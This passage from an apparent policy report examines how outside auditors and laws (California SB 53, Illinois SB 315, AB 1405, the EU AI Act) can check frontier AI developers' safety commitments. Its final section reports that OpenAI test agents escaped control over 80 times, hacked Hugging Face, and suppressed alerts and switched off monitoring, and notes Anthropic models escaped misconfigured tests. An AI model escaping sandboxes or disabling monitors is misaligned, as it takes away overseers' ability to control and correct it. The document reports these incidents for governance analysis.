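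The post agrees, on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that the determination may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The determination affects which safeguards are required, because Anthropic already treats the model as past CB-1 and would need to add further protections at CB-2.

### When a finding expires

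A finding about a safeguard applies to a particular model, set of filters and group of users, and it can become wrong when any of them changes. A new model version may phrase dangerous advice in ways that the old filter does not recognise. If a developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many legitimate biologists, the filter may let through some requests that it stopped in an earlier test. When a developer opens a model to a new group of users, the filter may face more capable attackers, or the new users' requests may not pass through it at all.

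Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might write: "From March to May, the filter ran on all four routes to version 2. This finding lapses if the developer changes the model or the filter, or opens a fifth route." Readers would then know when to stop relying on the finding, but only if someone tells them about the change.

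In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing jailbreaks and developers keep changing models. In their view, findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who may approve a release last longest. They cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, about three major releases would come out between one annual review and the next.

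Brundage and colleagues propose choosing the audit method according to how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change within minutes.

Such monitoring could have found the contractor gap quickly. A program would send a harmless test message through each route every hour and check that the filter recorded an alert. It would have to treat a missing alert as a failure, because the setting that caused the gap had also switched off the recording. It would also have to cover the contractors' platforms, so somebody would need to keep the list of routes complete as the company adds new ones.

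Event-triggered reviews bring in auditors when the danger is greatest. Homewood and colleagues point out that companies may resist these reviews because they can delay a release. Problems can also grow during a long period without a trigger. The developer has some control over whether an event counts as a trigger, for instance by calling a new model a minor update. The contract should therefore define triggers as events the auditor can observe, such as any change to the weights.

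### What internal auditors can do

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that reports to the board and is separate from the managers whose work it examines. Public companies and banks normally have one. According to Gomez and colleagues, the team is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. It proposes a plan based on the company's main risks and, once the board approves the plan, carries it out during the year.

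An internal audit team can examine a model that only employees use, months before an outside evaluator hears of it, and can return two weeks later to check whether engineers fixed a fault. It could also search the company's entire code for settings that bypass a filter, which few developers would let an outsider do. The board can also hear about a missed requirement from the team rather than from the manager who missed it.

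Anthropic has tried something loosely similar with an AI system. Before publishing its August risk report, it had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to much of the company's Slack, confidential documents and source code. The review took 24 minutes, according to Clubic. It found the section honest and broadly faithful to what the company believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The section cited a mechanism for excluding certain data, which had repeatedly failed for one collection of alignment research. This is useful evidence of how the mechanism worked in practice, and an outsider could not have found it by reading the section. However, a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, especially of a section about whether such models can be trusted.

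Internal auditors have a milder form of the same problem, because they depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an employee lead the internal audit function and bring in outside specialists. This would also help with the shortage of people who understand both auditing and advanced AI. The public would still not see the results unless the company published them. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety policies and gave seven of them a zero for internal audit, so at many developers an outside auditor may find no internal audit team to work with.

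Where a developer has an internal audit team, an outside auditor can use its work without taking it on trust. She can repeat a sample of its tests, read the findings that managers disputed, and ask the board what it did about them. If the team tested the filter on every route in March, she can spend her limited time on the routes added since.

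## When the law requires an outside check

Outside auditors have so far worked mostly on terms that developers were free to refuse. A law can instead require a developer to publish a safety policy, to follow it, or to let an outsider check compliance. California and New York require developers to publish a policy and follow it. Illinois will also require an outside check from 2028. The European Union relies more on tests of the model and on a regulator that can run its own tests.

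### Publishing a policy and following it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework".

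The policy must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights, manages the risks of using its models internally, and uses third parties to assess all this. The law does not set the thresholds, but it defines the catastrophe they are meant to prevent as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

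The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A model that only repeats a textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. The law's baseline is close to Google DeepMind's, a world without generative AI.

A company that breaks its own policy faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. A lapse like Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 could now have legal consequences. An auditor first has to identify which document the company published to satisfy the law. OpenAI, for instance, has both its Preparedness Framework and a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

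SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the policy, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a team stopped its elicitation early and sincerely concluded that the model was below a threshold, a court would still have to decide whether stopping then was reasonable. The court would probably need expert evidence of the kind an outside evaluator produces.

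The law gives the public little of that evidence. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may lawfully report no third-party involvement if its policy doesn't promise any. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the public cannot obtain through a records request.

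Employees who work on the most serious risks get some protection if they report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells one about a broken monitor would have to look for protection in other laws.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one regulatory template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same computing power and revenue thresholds for all three. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated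 violations. Neither New York nor California requires an audit.

### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

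The auditor assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act, including its requirement that the company follow its own safety policy. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor's report must describe every material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. If a policy promised biological tests every six months and the company ran them after nine, the delay would probably belong in the report even if the auditor judged that the company had substantially complied.

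Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" covers Accenture's business ties to Anthropic.

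The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. She could probably insist on seeing evaluation logs, since she can hardly judge compliance with a testing policy without them. It is much less clear whether "materials" include the model itself. If an auditor wanted two weeks with an unfiltered version to see whether more elicitation would push it over a threshold, she might need the company to agree voluntarily.

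Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A bad report doesn't automatically stop a release. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the published findings may matter more to it than the fine.

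### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the chaptered text, under which no developer has to engage one to build or run a model in the state. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

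A developer might still want such an audit in case someone later sues over harm its model caused. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. That is a sensible compromise, because complete protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

AB 1405 places stricter rules on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The law defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. SB 53 makes following a safety policy a legal duty, so a review of whether a developer followed its policy would probably count. A test of a model's capabilities probably would not count if it included no conclusion about the company's controls.

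The independence rules, in the text that CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) carries, are more specific than Illinois':

- An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, though a reasonable fee is allowed.
- She may not audit a system or control that she helped to design or operate.
- She may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.
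- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug its training, could therefore hardly audit the controls it had worked on. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic would also be harder to defend under the broader test of business relationships. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

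AB 1405 also requires the auditor to list the gaps in her evidence and access, which is close to the right Apollo Research wants evaluators to have. But she must give the report only to the company she audited, and the law does not require the company to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration and be referred to the Attorney General.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum sees the two laws as the first step towards audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). Under the statutes, however, the first compulsory audits of a safety policy begin in 2028, in Illinois.

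### The European rules

The EU AI Act applies to a wider set of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the company's revenue. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure.

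These duties are broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a safety policy, implement it, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

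The chapter also calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. Evaluators should get adequate time, computing power and access. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, which is necessary to test a threshold properly.

A signatory can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model on the risk in question. The second is when the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

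There are good reasons for both exceptions. Retesting every minor update would waste the time of scarce specialists, and a developer cannot hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer is the first to judge whether a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, and that is close to the claim an outside evaluator would check. The search for an evaluator could also fail because the developer offered poor terms. A supervisor should therefore ask to see its call for evaluators and any offers that evaluators turned down.

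Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they don't establish compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 allows it to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

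### What each law lets an outsider check

The American columns describe the duties of large frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027; policy and audit in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's powers since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Presumed over 10²⁵ calculations |
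| Publish a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories give it to the AI Office and publish a summary if necessary |
| Follow the policy | Yes | Yes, on California's template | Yes | Signatories undertake to |
| Outside check of compliance | None required | None required | Independent auditor, every year | The Commission, when it chooses |
| Outside test of the model | Only if the policy promises one | Only if the policy promises one | No clear right | External evaluators, with two exceptions; the Commission |
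| Access for the outsider | Whatever the company agrees | Whatever the company agrees | All materials reasonably necessary | Adequate access for evaluators; API and source code for the Commission |
| Published findings | The company's summaries of its risk assessments | The company's transparency reports | Summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| Consequences of failure | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |

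Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Illinois, which requires independent verification, with California, New York and the EU, where developers mainly assess and disclose their own risks. The contrast is fair for California and New York but understates the European rules, which provide for outside testing of the model even though they require no annual audit of the company.

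Checking a capability-triggered safeguard requires evidence of both what the model can do and whether its developer did what its policy requires. An Illinois auditor could discover that a company skipped half the tests in its policy but might be unable to learn what those tests would have shown. A European evaluator could find that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed without learning whether the filters had run on every route to the model for the past year. Of these outsiders, only the Commission has the legal power to collect both kinds of evidence, and it has to decide to use that power and find people able to do the work.

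### Whether the law rewards vague policies

Suppose two developers both leave their biological filters off for 11 months on platforms that contractors use. The first had promised in its policy to send a test message through every route each week, while the second had promised only to apply filters "as appropriate". The first has broken its policy and can be fined in California, and an Illinois auditor would have to report the deviation. The second may not have broken its policy at all. Both developers therefore have a legal reason to choose vaguer wording next time.

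The main objection to laws that bind a developer to its own policy is that the developer controls what the policy says, and the texts of the laws support this objection. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, and a loose description may be enough. A company can also change its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

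There is little evidence yet about how strong the effect is. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" throughout companies' policies in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create this hedging. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced several firm commitments with public goals. The timing fits the objection, but the company gave other reasons, chiefly that its competitors had not accepted the same limits.

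The usual reply is that a regulator or a standard can set the minimum, so a company gains nothing by promising less. In functional safety, an engineer cannot avoid a SIL 3 requirement by writing a less demanding company policy, because the required level comes from a shared table. The European code does some of this by specifying when outsiders must test a model. SB 813 could eventually help too, since it requires working groups of AI engineers and safety experts to identify standards for auditors, but it creates no liability solely for failing to meet one.

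A legal minimum can be as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. If a law demands "adequate" safeguards, somebody still has to decide what is adequate, but the developer no longer makes the final decision alone. A detailed minimum leaves less to interpretation, but the tests of dangerous abilities it specifies go out of date within months.

The reply is strongest for duties that stay useful as models change. A law could require a developer to record how hard it tried to elicit a model's abilities, to test filters on every route, and to give an auditor a version of the model without safeguards. These duties don't depend on which virus or hacking task testers use next year, and each would let an auditor say plainly that a company had failed to comply.

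### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

At federal level, the United States has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord gives developers another reason to invite auditors in, but it gives auditors no right of access.

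The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make independent audits a federal requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with other members of both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would increase with a developer's size and that its uniform national standards are meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress had not passed the bill when MLex wrote about it in September.

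The bill addresses the vagueness objection by setting one public standard for both developers and verifiers, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. A verifier could therefore find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own policy. The government would license competing verification organisations, let them improve their own methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

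Competition could also push verifiers towards leniency, since developers would prefer whichever verifier was most likely to pass them. The threat of losing a licence would discourage this only if someone noticed the bad work, which might take years because catastrophes are rare. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

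CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan to require companies to submit their technology to third-party reviews. If the federal bill passed, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of SB 315, because the state law lets its emergency management agency recognise substantially equivalent federal rules.

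### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

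IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. It falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a separate claim under SB 53. A state can therefore challenge a developer's safety statements without an audit law, and in principle it could treat a broken voluntary promise as deceptive.

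Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which disclosed more than 80 occasions on which agents under test had escaped its control, according to the complaint as reported by IBTimes UK. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The Attorney General's office had served an investigative subpoena that month, which no hired evaluator has the power to do. Even so, Bonta says the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

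In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replies that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also says the company has cooperated with the Attorney General and will continue to. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke out of misconfigured tests. But the fact that other laboratories share the problem does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and no court has yet ruled on whether they were.

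California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would come to $200,000 per defendant, though the state may count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, and these remedies could matter far more than the penalties.
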